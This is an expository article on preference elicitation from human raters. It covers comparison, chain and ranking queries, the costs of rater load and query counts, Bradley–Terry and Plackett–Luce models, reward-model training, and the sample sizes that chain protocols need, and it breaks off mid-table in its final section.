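# Cognitive load and the number of queries in eliciting rankings from human raters

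## What raters are asked, what is recovered and how the cost is counted

Preference elicitation means asking people, called raters, questions to learn how they rank a set of items. Pollsters do it with candidates, market researchers with products, and AI developers with a language model's responses to a prompt. Answering takes effort, and an organiser can ask many raters for a little each or fewer raters for more each.

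Raters judging ten responses to one prompt can be asked three kinds of question. The smallest useful one is a comparison, which shows a rater two responses and asks which is better. A larger question asks for the best of a few responses, say four. The rater can answer it with a chain of three comparisons, first between two responses, then between the winner and a third, and then between the winner of that and the fourth. The largest question is a ranking query, which asks for all ten responses in order from best to worst. A ranking query can also cover a smaller subset. Whatever one rater is given in one step counts as one query, whether it is a single comparison, a chain or a ranking.

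Full rankings are the most informative answers and the hardest to give. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, points out that people must work out their complete preferences before they can report them, which is difficult without guidance. A series of simple comparisons provides that guidance, and comparisons also serve as a common unit for measuring effort. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, describe both chains and rankings as sequences of comparisons and use the number of comparisons as a proxy for cognitive load, though how well it tracks the effort people feel is an empirical question.

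### What "recovering a ranking" can mean

The organiser may want one rater's own ranking of the ten responses. Conitzer mostly studies this goal, which he distinguishes from finding the group's winner or ranking. Other people's answers help with this goal only if their preferences share some structure with that rater's.

A different aim is to find one order that holds for everybody. This assumes that some responses really are better than others and that each rater perceives the true order with some error. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, trace the idea to Condorcet, who in the 18th century imagined voters who each rank any two candidates correctly with the same probability, greater than one half. The task is then to find the order under which the observed votes are most probable. Adding raters makes the result much more reliable. If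 each rater is right about a pair with probability 0.6 and the raters err independently, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time.

The remaining possibility is that there is no correct order, because people want different things. For example, some raters prefer a blunt answer to a personal question and others a gentle one. The organiser can then recover the distribution of orders in the population, meaning how common each order is. Ouaguenouni and colleagues work with this target, treating a population as a probability distribution over rankings and a rater as one draw from it. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible orders, so nobody estimates the whole distribution directly. The practical goal is to estimate summary shares, such as the fraction of people who prefer one response to another, or who put a given response first among three. More raters make those shares more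 precise but don't remove the disagreement.

The same answers can serve either of the last two aims. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. If there is one shared order, this is fair evidence that A is better and that 40 raters made a mistake. If people's preferences differ, the same result gives an estimate of 40% for the share of people better served by B. The count alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is right. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automated raters, describes the same division in research on data labelling, contrasting older models that infer a single "gold standard" label from unreliable annotators with newer research that treats disagreement on subjective tasks as a reproducible signal.

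### Load, number of queries and total comparisons

Three quantities describe what an elicitation costs. The load, λ, is the largest number of comparisons that any one rater must make. The number of queries, N, is how many queries the organiser puts. The total comparisons, B, are those of all raters together. If query j takes $c_j$ comparisons and each rater answers only one query, as in the protocols of Ouaguenouni and colleagues, then

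$$B=\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j, \qquad \lambda=\max_{j} c_j,$$

and N is also the number of raters. When raters come back for several queries, λ has to include everything that one person does, and N is no longer a headcount.

The phrase "number of queries" often causes confusion because some authors mean N by it and others mean B. Suppose the organiser wants 100 answers on each of the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs among the ten responses, or 4,500 answers in total. If each rater compares one pair, N and B are both 4,500. If each rater instead orders three responses, each order contains an answer on three pairs, so N falls to 1,500, provided the organiser spreads the triples evenly. But ordering three responses can take three comparisons, so B is still 1,500 × 3 = 4,500.

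Both usages occur in the literature. Conitzer uses "comparison query" to mean a single comparison, so his query counts are comparison counts. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, a query is typically one pair, in which case N and B are equal. B matters more to an organiser who pays per judgment, and N matters more to one who has access to only 200 cardiologists.

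The tie at 4,500 depends on counting three comparisons, the worst case, for every triple. A rater who prefers A to B and then B to C needs only two. If all six orders are equally likely, the average is 8/3 comparisons, and the total falls to 4,000. Organisers usually plan for the worst case because they cannot know beforehand which raters will finish early.

### Why ten items need 22 comparisons and not 45

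The rater who finished early relied on transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so the third comparison is unnecessary. The saving becomes large with more items. Ordering a set by comparisons is what computer scientists call sorting, and one simple method is to add responses to a ranked list one at a time. The rater compares each new response with the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on until it has a place. The second response needs one comparison, the third and fourth at most two each, the fifth to eighth at most three each, and the ninth and tenth at most four each, for a total of at most 25. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a method in 1959 that needs at most 22.

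No method can guarantee a full ranking of ten items in fewer than 22 comparisons. The rater's ranking could be any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so 21 comparisons, however well they are chosen, can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders, which is too few. Twenty-two can distinguish up to 4,194,304. For k items, the same argument gives a minimum of log₂(k!) comparisons, rounded up. This bound is exact for ten items and very nearly exact for other small sets. For twelve items, the bound is 29 and the true minimum is 30.

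Sorting a small set saves few comparisons over asking about every pair. Ordering four items takes up to five comparisons out of six possible pairs, while ordering twenty takes up to 62 out of 190. These counts assume that any order is possible, and fewer comparisons are enough when preferences have a known structure. For example, suppose the items are ten possible sizes for a budget, and each person has a favourite and prefers sizes closer to it on either side. Conitzer's algorithm then finds a person's full order in at most 12 comparisons.

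However, transitivity can fail for a group even when it holds for each rater. Suppose one rater ranks three items A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. An organiser who learns from some raters that A beats B, and from others that B beats C, therefore cannot in general infer the result for A and C. To save comparisons by transitivity, the organiser has to give several of them to the same rater. This raises the load, which is why λ conflicts with the other two costs.

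### Comparing protocols that differ on several costs

A protocol is a complete plan of which queries to ask and how many raters to give them to. One protocol dominates another if it reaches the same target, is no worse on any cost and is better on at least one. A protocol that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto-optimal protocols form the Pareto frontier. Among these protocols, lowering one cost means raising another.

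Here are four ways to obtain the 100 answers on each of the 45 pairs, with every query at its worst-case length.

| What each rater does | Load λ | Queries N | Total comparisons B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one pair | 1 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Puts three responses in order | 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Puts all ten in order | 22 | 100 | 2,200 |
| Compares all 45 pairs one by one | 45 | 100 | 4,500 |

If raters answer without error, the last row is a poor choice by any measure, because putting ten responses in order gives the same information for half the load. An organiser who cares about λ and N has no reason to reject the row for three responses, which puts more load on each rater than single pairs do but needs far fewer raters. Single pairs dominate it on λ and B, because the total is the same and the load is lower. Ouaguenouni and colleagues draw their frontier between λ and B, so they exclude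 rankings of three when the target is pairwise shares. Readers therefore need to know which quantities were counted to interpret a claim that a format is efficient.

### Two models of how people choose

So far the answers have been free of error, or the noise has had no particular form. To turn noisy comparisons into scores, most practitioners use the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, each item i has a positive strength $\gamma_i$, whose logarithm $u_i$ is its utility. The probability that a rater prefers i to j is

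$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in utilities. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the differences, and so the probabilities, unchanged.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks a favourite from the full set with probability proportional to strength, then picks again from what is left, until one item remains. If $i_1$ is the item in first place, $i_2$ the item in second place and so on, the probability of an order of k items is

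$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{\gamma_{i_j}}{\gamma_{i_j}+\gamma_{i_{j+1}}+\dots+\gamma_{i_k}}.$$

If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probabilities of the three orders that place A above B add up to 3/5, the Bradley–Terry probability for that pair.

Both models are simple because they make strong assumptions. Ten items have 45 pairwise probabilities, and Bradley–Terry derives all of them from nine free numbers. It always implies one consistent order of the items, so no choice of utilities can reproduce a Condorcet cycle. Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds between two items stay the same whichever other items are offered. This is doubtful when two responses are near-copies, since a copy should take first choices mainly from the response it resembles. Fang and colleagues note that researchers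 often keep the assumption because it makes the mathematics tractable.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments instead of a hand-written objective. For a language model, the developer has the model write two or more responses to each of many prompts and asks raters which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by scoring each response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general procedure as a cycle in which new queries improve the reward model and the reward model guides further training.

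The Bradley–Terry model normally links comparisons to scores, with the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x replacing a utility. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the penalty for each comparison as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Because one scoring function covers all prompts, it can also score responses that no rater has seen.

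Rankings can be used in the same process. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the case in which the true reward is a linear function and raters follow the Plackett–Luce model. In this case, splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting the ranking as a whole both converge to the true reward as data accumulate, but fitting the whole ranking makes better use of large samples.

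Standard practice pools the answers of all raters and fits a single score to them. This works well when raters share the same order and noise accounts for their differences. It is harder to justify when raters hold different values, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists as a source of disagreement along with ambiguity and subjective interpretation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a pooled score is never a neutral record of human preference, because it depends on the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss function. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A, a Bradley–Terry fit to that pair alone puts A's score about 0.41 ahead, whether the other 40 misjudged the responses or wanted something else.

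## The least each rater must be asked

Some facts about a population have no effect on the answers to small queries, so adding raters cannot reveal them.

Suppose two populations each rank three items, A, B and C. In the mixed population, all six orders are equally common. In the split population, half the people rank the items A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In both populations, half the people prefer A to B, and the same is true of every other pair. An organiser who asks a million people to compare one pair each gets the same result from either population, apart from sampling error.

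But a third of the mixed population has B as their favourite, while nobody in the split population does. Asking each person to pick the best of the three reveals this difference after about 20 answers, each of which takes two successive comparisons.

### The plurality matrix and the level of a statistic

Ouaguenouni and colleagues arrange such facts in a table that they call the plurality matrix. It has one row for every subset of two or more items, and the row gives the share of the population that puts each member of the subset first within it. The number of items in the subset is the degree of the row, so pairwise shares have degree 2. These are the matrices of the two populations:

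| Subset | Mixed population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| A, C | A 1/2, C 1/2 | A 1/2, C 1/2 |
| B, C | B 1/2, C 1/2 | B 1/2, C 1/2 |
| A, B, C | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 | A 1/2, B 0, C 1/2 |

The degree 3 rows do not determine the degree 2 rows either. If the three orders of a Condorcet cycle are equally common, each item is the favourite of a third of the people, as in the mixed population, but A beats B in two thirds of comparisons. For ten items, the matrix has 45 rows of degree 2, 120 of degree 3 and 1,013 in total.

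The level of a statistic is the smallest degree that is enough to compute it. An item's Borda score, the average number of other items that people rank below it, has level 2 because it is the sum of the item's pairwise shares. The agreement index also has level 2. It averages $|2p-1|$ over all pairs, where p is the share of people who prefer one item to the other. It runs from 0 when every pair is evenly split to 1 when everyone agrees, and it is 0 in both populations above.

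Rank variance, which measures how widely people differ about an item's place, has level 3. The reason is visible in its formula. For a given rater, let $X_b$ be 1 if the rater prefers item a to item b and 0 otherwise. With m items, the rank of a is then m minus the sum of all the $X_b$. The variance of a sum consists of the variance of each term and the covariance of each pair of terms. The covariance of $X_b$ and $X_c$ depends on how many people prefer a to both b and c, and those are the people who put a first among the three. Writing $p_{ab}$ for the share that prefers a to b and $p_{abc}$ for the share that puts a first among a, b and c, the result is

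$$\operatorname{Var}(r_a)=\sum_{b}p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})+\sum_{b\neq c}\left(p_{abc}-p_{ab}\,p_{ac}\right),$$

where b and c run over the other items and the second sum counts each pair of them twice. For item A, the first sum is 1/2 in both populations. The second is 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6 in the mixed population and 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2 in the split one. The variances are therefore 2/3 and 1, and the whole difference comes from the triple.

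Divisiveness is another statistic of level 3. Each other item splits the population into people who prefer the given item to it and people who don't. An item's divisiveness is the gap between its average ranks in these two groups, averaged over all the other items. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show how this differs from variance in an example with 15 items. If half the population ranks an item first and the other half ranks it last, its variance is 49 and its divisiveness is 14. If only 5% rank it first and 95% rank it last, the variance falls to 9.31 but the divisiveness stays at 14.

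Choices from sets of three do not fully determine how a population ranks the items either. For every degree, Ouaguenouni and colleagues show how to build two populations that have the same shares up to that degree and different shares at the next one. In one of their examples, the two populations rank five items and differ only in where they place one of them, F. In one population, F is equally likely to be in any of the five places. In the other, 15% of people rank it first, 35% second, 5% third, 25% fourth and 20% last. The other four items fill the remaining places at random in both. In both populations, F wins half of its paired comparisons and is the favourite of a third of people in any set of three that includes it. The difference first appears in sets of four, where F is the favourite of 25% of people in one population and 23.75% in the other.

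Such differences also occur in real data. Skewness, the asymmetry of an item's ranks, has level 4, and kurtosis, which reflects how much weight lies at the extremes, has level 5. In an online survey about the 2017 French presidential election, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon would both count as highly contested by rank variance alone, but skewness and kurtosis separate them. The data come only from voters who ranked all 22 candidates. Ouaguenouni and colleagues warn that these voters are probably unusually engaged and that they underrepresent Le Pen's supporters.

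### Why degree ℓ takes ℓ − 1 comparisons

To estimate shares of degree ℓ, an organiser needs raters who each make at least ℓ − 1 comparisons. The proof by Ouaguenouni and colleagues concerns a single rater. Each of the ℓ items can be drawn as a dot, with a line between any two items the rater compares. Connecting ℓ dots takes at least ℓ − 1 lines, and connecting them through items outside the set takes even more. With fewer lines, some item b has no connection to the rater's favourite, a. The answers are then consistent with either a or b ranking higher, so they cannot establish that a is the favourite.

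The organiser needs to know only a share, not any one person's favourite, so this argument does not rule out combining incomplete answers from many raters. The two populations with item F show that this doesn't work either. Suppose the target has degree 4 and each rater makes only two comparisons. Two comparisons can connect F to at most two other items, so they reveal at most F's place in a set of three. In both populations, F is equally likely to be first, second or third in any such set. Any comparison not connected to F involves items whose order is random in both populations. Each combination of answers is therefore as common in one population as in the other, whichever two comparisons the organiser chooses and even if the second depends on the first answer. The same reasoning covers every other degree, using the corresponding pair of populations.

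The bound is the best possible, since a chain over ℓ items finds the rater's favourite in exactly ℓ − 1 comparisons. It gives the minimum load on each rater for a statistic of a given level.

| What the organiser wants to know | Level | Least load λ |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score, agreement index | 2 | 1 |
| Rank variance, divisiveness | 3 | 2 |
| Skewness of an item's ranks | 4 | 3 |
| Each item's share of first places among ten | 10 | 9 |

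### Elections that partial ballots cannot settle

The last row of the table matters for elections because plurality voting elects the candidate with the most first places. In *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) asked which elections an organiser can settle if each voter ranks only t of the m candidates. They assumed the easiest case, in which the organiser learns the exact distribution of orders for every set of t candidates. Even then, if t is smaller than m, no method can guarantee a better than 1 in m chance of naming the plurality winner, the same as a random guess.

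The proof uses a population in which candidates A and B are always next to each other. Each of the other candidates is equally likely to go above or below this pair, and the candidates on each side are in random order. A comes before B if the number of candidates above the pair is even, and after B if it is odd. Zero is even, so A is first whenever no candidates are above the pair, and B is never first.

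Now swap A and B throughout, so that only B can be first. A ballot that leaves out any candidate cannot show the swap. If A or B is missing, the swap is hidden because the two always occupy neighbouring places. If another candidate is missing, the ballot doesn't show whether that candidate was above the pair, so the number of candidates above the pair is as likely to be even as odd. With three candidates, this construction gives the split population from the start of this section. In the swapped copy, half the people rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B.

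Extra comparisons cannot make up for leaving out a candidate. A voter who ranks nine of ten candidates makes up to 19 comparisons, yet a full set of such ballots still doesn't identify the plurality winner. A chain over all ten candidates takes only nine comparisons per voter and does identify the winner. Each rater must therefore make a minimum number of comparisons, and those comparisons must also connect all the items.

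Halpern and colleagues also determine exactly which points systems work with partial ballots. These systems give a candidate a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. With ballots on t candidates, the points must in effect be a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 in the place. Ballots on two candidates allow only points that change in equal steps, as in the Borda count. Ballots on three also allow points that depend on the square of the place, which helps explain why rank variance needs triples. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest, which requires a polynomial of degree m − 1 and therefore ballots on all m candidates. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, also requires complete ballots.

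Pairwise shares limit how many people can rank an item first. If only 30% of people prefer A to B, no more than 30% can rank A first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the full set of first-choice shares that fit given pairwise data. It uses this set to train AI systems that select each response with a probability related to the share of people who like it best. But the limits can be wide. When every pairwise share is 1/2, as in the mixed and split populations, an item's share of first places can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

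### When pairs are enough

Pairwise comparisons are enough if preferences have a suitable structure. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the first-choice shares in any set are proportional to the items' strengths. Pairwise shares determine those strengths up to a common factor, because the ratio of two items' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. If A beats C in 3/4 of comparisons and B beats C in 2/3, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 3:2:1. The model therefore gives first-choice shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 without any rater having considered all three items together.

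Preferences that fall off on either side of a favourite, as in the earlier example of budget sizes, are called single-peaked. Pairs are enough for them too, if the organiser knows the items' order along the line. Suppose the items are a small, a medium and a large budget, and that 30% of people prefer small to medium and 75% prefer medium to large. Anyone who prefers small to medium must also prefer medium to large, so the 75% consists of those 30% and the 45% whose favourite is medium. Small is the favourite of 30% and large of 25%. The same subtraction works for larger sets, using each item's comparisons with its two neighbours on the line.

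The organiser risks assuming the wrong structure. In the split population, all pairwise shares are 1/2, which fits the Plackett–Luce model perfectly with three equal strengths. The model then implies that a third of people have B as their favourite, although nobody does. Assuming single-peaked preferences on the line A, B, C gives the correct share of zero, but putting B at one end of the line gives 1/2. All three assumptions fit the pairwise data equally well, so more pairwise data would not expose the mistake. Ouaguenouni and colleagues note that organisers rarely know the line in advance. A small sample of two-comparison chains would check the assumed structure directly, because it measures the first-choice shares that the structure predicts.

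### Average utility and repeated comparisons

The statistics so far depend only on the order in which people rank items. An organiser may also care how strongly people feel, and look for the item with the highest average utility. One comparison per rater can pick the wrong item even when there are only two.

Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in utility multiplied by a sharpness β = 4. For 75% of raters, A is better by 0.2, and for the other 25%, B is better by 0.7. The average difference is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.7 = −0.025, so B has the higher average utility. Raters in the larger group choose A 69% of the time, and those in the smaller group choose it 6% of the time, so A wins 0.75 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.06, or about 53%, of comparisons.

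A wins because the logistic curve flattens as differences grow. A difference of 0.7 is 3.5 times as large as one of 0.2, but it moves the chance of winning only about 2.3 times as far from 50%. If everyone found A better by 0.032, A would also win 53% of comparisons, and ranking it first would be correct. With one comparison per rater, the two situations produce the same data, however many raters take part.

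In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) credit the general impossibility result to Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), who studied whether training on preferences serves people's preferences. They then consider what happens when each rater compares the same pair d times on the same task. Two comparisons are enough to reveal the difference between the situations above. In the population with two groups, 36% of raters choose A both times, compared with 28% if everyone feels the same.

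Aiyer and Shao prove that on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions are necessary and sufficient, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two items. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly fixed number of comparisons per rater.

The number of comparisons each rater answers, d, limits what can be learned from the population. If a rater chooses A with probability p, the probability of choosing it in a particular w of d comparisons is $p^w(1-p)^{d-w}$, a polynomial of degree d in p. The population's answers therefore determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to $p^d$. The utility difference is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is not a polynomial. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that agree on the first d averages but have opposite winners. The gap that can be hidden this way equals the error of the best degree-d polynomial approximation to the utility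 difference. This error shrinks exponentially as d grows, but no faster than $\tanh(\beta/4)^d/d$, so smaller gaps remain undetectable.

To show that so few repetitions are also sufficient, they need a good estimate of each rater's utility difference. The obvious estimate replaces p by the fraction of comparisons that A won and cuts off the result at −1 and 1, the largest possible differences. But if a rater's true difference is 1, errors can then only go downwards, and averaging over more raters does not cancel them. The remaining bias is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, so this method needs at least of order 1/Δ² repetitions. A better estimate starts from the series

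$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Suppose A wins w of the d comparisons. The harmonic estimator is $(H_w-H_{d-w})/\beta$, where $H_k$ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and $H_0$ is 0. If β is 4 and A wins three out of four, the estimate is (11/6 − 1)/4, or about 0.21. If A wins all four, the estimate is about 0.52, whereas the formula with the raw fraction would give infinity. On average, the harmonic estimator equals the first d terms of the series divided by β, and the missing terms shrink exponentially with d. Aiyer and Shao get the same order of repetitions by recalibrating the cut-off estimates.

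In the example with β = 4, the harmonic estimator still puts A ahead after ten repetitions, even with unlimited raters, and puts B ahead from the eleventh. The constant hidden in "order log(1/Δ)" can be much larger than this suggests, because the guarantee has to cover every possible population. For a gap of 0.025, the bias bound that Aiyer and Shao use requires about 15 repetitions if β is 1 and about 200 if β is 4. When β is high, raters with strong preferences give the same answer almost every time, and only their rare exceptions show how strong the preference is.

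Another of their methods lowers the average number of comparisons. It uses the fact that $p^k$ is the probability that A wins the first k comparisons. The organiser draws a random number K for each rater, with larger values less likely, and asks for K comparisons. For each k up to K, the estimate goes up by 1/k if the first k answers all favour A and down by 1/k if they all favour B. The organiser divides each step by the probability of reaching k, to compensate for raters who stopped earlier, and divides the total by β. This is called a Russian Roulette estimator, after a technique from early computer simulation. The average number of comparisons per rater stays constant however small Δ is. The maximum is still of order log(1/Δ), so the method reduces the total comparisons B but leaves the load λ unchanged.

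Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated raters. In one set of experiments, they ranked five models with Δ = 0.015 and varied how much the raters differed while keeping the average utilities fixed. In another, they built utilities from about 140,000 votes on Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. They grouped the prompts into 30 clusters, chose five models with Δ = 0.005, and gradually shifted the observed mix of prompts towards a mix designed to be hard for the obvious estimate. That estimate needed many more repetitions as conditions became harder, while the other three methods were barely affected. For values of Δ from 0.06 down to 0.002, the Russian Roulette estimator used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per rater.

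Existing data rarely contain the repetitions that these methods need. Aiyer and Shao point out that Arena's data from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### What repeated answers show about disagreement

Repetition also helps an organiser find out why raters disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a comparison in which raters split evenly between two items. Half may firmly prefer one item and half the other, every rater may be choosing at random, or the form may have forced a choice when nobody had a preference. An organiser who collects only one forced choice per rater cannot tell these cases apart.

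If each rater compares the same pair twice, the organiser can distinguish persistent disagreement between raters from inconsistency in each rater's own answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that what they call persistent disagreement, a number between 0 and 1, is twice the difference between the probability that two different raters disagree and the probability that one rater gives two different answers. In the example with β = 4, different raters disagree 50% of the time and the same rater gives different answers 35% of the time, so persistent disagreement is about 0.3. Two comparisons are therefore enough to reveal that raters differ, although the harmonic estimator needed eleven to determine which item they value more on average.

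An option to answer "neither" is enough to detect a missing preference, without extra comparisons. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both repetitions and this option to decide reliably whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the system or ask a better question.

Larger queries are an alternative to repeating small ones. Saravanan and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) found that two-way comparisons cannot always identify hidden types of rater in a population, while three-way preferences or rankings can.

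### If raters remember their answers

The results on repetition assume that a rater's answers to the same pair are independent. This is doubtful when the pair is two texts that the rater read a minute ago, because raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to save effort or to appear consistent. If raters always do this, a thousand comparisons of the same pair provide no more information than one, and the impossibility result applies again.

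Partial memory does less damage to the estimate of average utility. Suppose each answer after the first has a 20% chance of being a copy of the first. In the example with β = 4, the Russian Roulette estimator then needs a limit of at least 14 comparisons, instead of 11, to rank B first. If the chance of copying is 95%, it ranks A first whatever the limit.

The measure of persistent disagreement is more easily distorted. Suppose raters have no lasting preference and choose at random, but copy their first answer 30% of the time when asked again. Two different raters then disagree in half of cases, and a rater contradicts their own first answer in 35%, almost the same as in the example with two real groups. An organiser would wrongly conclude that the raters want different things, when they are only remembering what they said. Saravanan and colleagues, and Aiyer and Shao, generate their simulated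 answers independently, so their experiments cannot show how large this problem is with real people.

An organiser can weaken the effect of memory by spacing out repetitions and putting other questions between them. If the items are models, each one can also write a new response to the same prompt every time, so that the rater has no earlier answer to copy. This is impossible with reward-model data, where the items are the responses themselves and the rater has to judge the same two texts again.

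## Chain protocols: finding the best of a small set

A chain finds a rater's favourite among k items in k − 1 comparisons, and along the way it reveals the rater's favourite in several smaller sets.

Suppose a rater ranks four responses C, A, D, B from best to worst, and the organiser presents them in the order A, B, C, D.

| Comparison | Winner | What the organiser learns |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | A | A is the favourite of A and B |
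| A with C | C | C is the favourite of A, B and C |
| C with D | C | C is the favourite of all four |

The winner of each comparison is the rater's favourite among all the items presented so far. This rater never compares B with C, but C ranks above B by transitivity. The items presented so far form a prefix of the chain, and the favourite among them is the prefix winner. A four-item chain has three prefix winners, one each for the first two items, the first three and all four. The organiser doesn't learn some of the ranking, such as whether this rater ranks D above A.

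### From one rater to a population

Ouaguenouni and colleagues propose a protocol in which the organiser chooses k items and an order for each query, and gives each query to a new rater. Suppose 500 people, drawn at random from the population, each go through the chain A, B, C, D. If 30% of the population would put C first among A, B and C, each rater has a 30% chance of making C the winner of that prefix. The fraction of the 500 chains in which C wins the prefix is an unbiased estimate of the population share, meaning it is right on average.

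This works because the organiser chose the prefix before the rater answered anything. Everyone who gets this chain reveals their favourite among A, B and C, whatever their ranking. The second comparison, however, depends on the first answer. Raters who prefer A to B compare A with C, and the rest compare B with C. The proportion who choose C over A is therefore measured only among people who prefer A to B, and it can differ from the proportion in the whole population.

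A chain over k items thus gives one sample for each degree from 2 to k. Samples from the same rater are related, since a rater whose favourite of the four is A also picks A from every earlier prefix that contains it. This does no harm, because the estimate for any one subset uses only one sample per rater.

### How many raters a chain protocol needs

Suppose the organiser has m items and wants to estimate every share of degree ℓ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates should be within ε of the true shares.

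Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent yes-or-no observations lies far from its true value. If $\hat p$ is the estimate of a share p from T raters, then

$$P\left(|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}.$$

This covers one share. There are $\binom{m}{\ell}$ subsets of ℓ items with ℓ shares each, so the number of shares is $Q=\ell\binom{m}{\ell}$. The chance that at least one estimate misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound. The total is at most $2Qe^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$, and setting this equal to δ gives

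$$T=\frac{\ln(2Q/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

T is the number of samples each subset needs. A chain over ℓ items supplies one sample of degree ℓ for one subset, so the organiser needs

$$N=\binom{m}{\ell}\,T$$

raters, each with a load of ℓ − 1. With ten items and with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formulas give these figures:

| Degree ℓ | Subsets | Samples per subset T | Raters N | Load λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
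| 2 | 45 | 1,638 | 73,710 | 1 |
| 3 | 120 | 1,915 | 229,800 | 2 |
| 4 | 210 | 2,085 | 437,850 | 3 |
| 5 | 252 | 2,166 | 545,832 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,199 | 1,199 | 9 |

T changes little because the number of shares enters only through a logarithm. The number of raters depends mostly on the number of subsets, which peaks at degree 5 and then falls. Estimating the share of people who put each item first among all ten takes only 1,199 raters, because there is only one subset to cover, but each rater makes nine comparisons. At every degree, halving ε quadruples the number of raters, whereas cutting δ from 5% to 1% adds only 322 samples per subset.

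These numbers are sufficient but often larger than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality also covers shares near 1/2, which are the hardest to estimate. In the mixed population, where all orders are equally common, every share of degree 3 is 1/3. A normal approximation with the same union bound then gives about 1,290 samples per triple instead of 1,915.

The organiser also needs fewer raters when the population is small, because nobody answers twice and each answer leaves fewer people whose answers are unknown. For a population of n people, Ouaguenouni and colleagues replace T with T(n + 1)/(n + T). In a population of 1,199, 600 raters are enough for the last row of the table. The reduction is below 2% when there are at least 50 subsets to cover, because a population large enough for the protocol is then much larger than T.

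The formula for N assumes that the organiser spreads the chains evenly over the subsets. Drawing a subset at random for each rater would leave the least sampled of the 120 triples about 100 answers short.

### Why longer chains don't save raters

For shares of degree 3, five-item chains require as many raters as three-item chains, because a five-item chain has only one prefix of three items and each rater still supplies one sample for one triple. N stays at 229,800, while the load on each rater doubles from two comparisons to four. Ouaguenouni and colleagues call the last two items fillers. Giving each rater two separate three-item chains would also take four comparisons, but would halve the number of raters to 114,900.

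The later comparisons are useful if the organiser wants several degrees. Rank variance, for example, requires shares of degrees 2 and 3, and three-item chains supply both. If the organiser also spreads the opening pairs evenly, 229,800 chains give each of the 45 pairs about 5,100 samples, three times as many as needed. But very long chains give too few samples for the lower degrees. The 1,199 chains over all ten items give each pair only about 27.

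### How extra answers from a chain create bias

A chain contains more answers than its prefix winners, but Ouaguenouni and colleagues use an example to show how using them all can go wrong. Apart from its letters, the example is the split population from the previous section, in which half the people prefer B to A. The organiser gives everyone a three-item chain, uses all six orders equally often, and records a preference between A and B whenever the chain reveals one.

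| Order of the chain | Rater who ranks A, B, C | Rater who ranks C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
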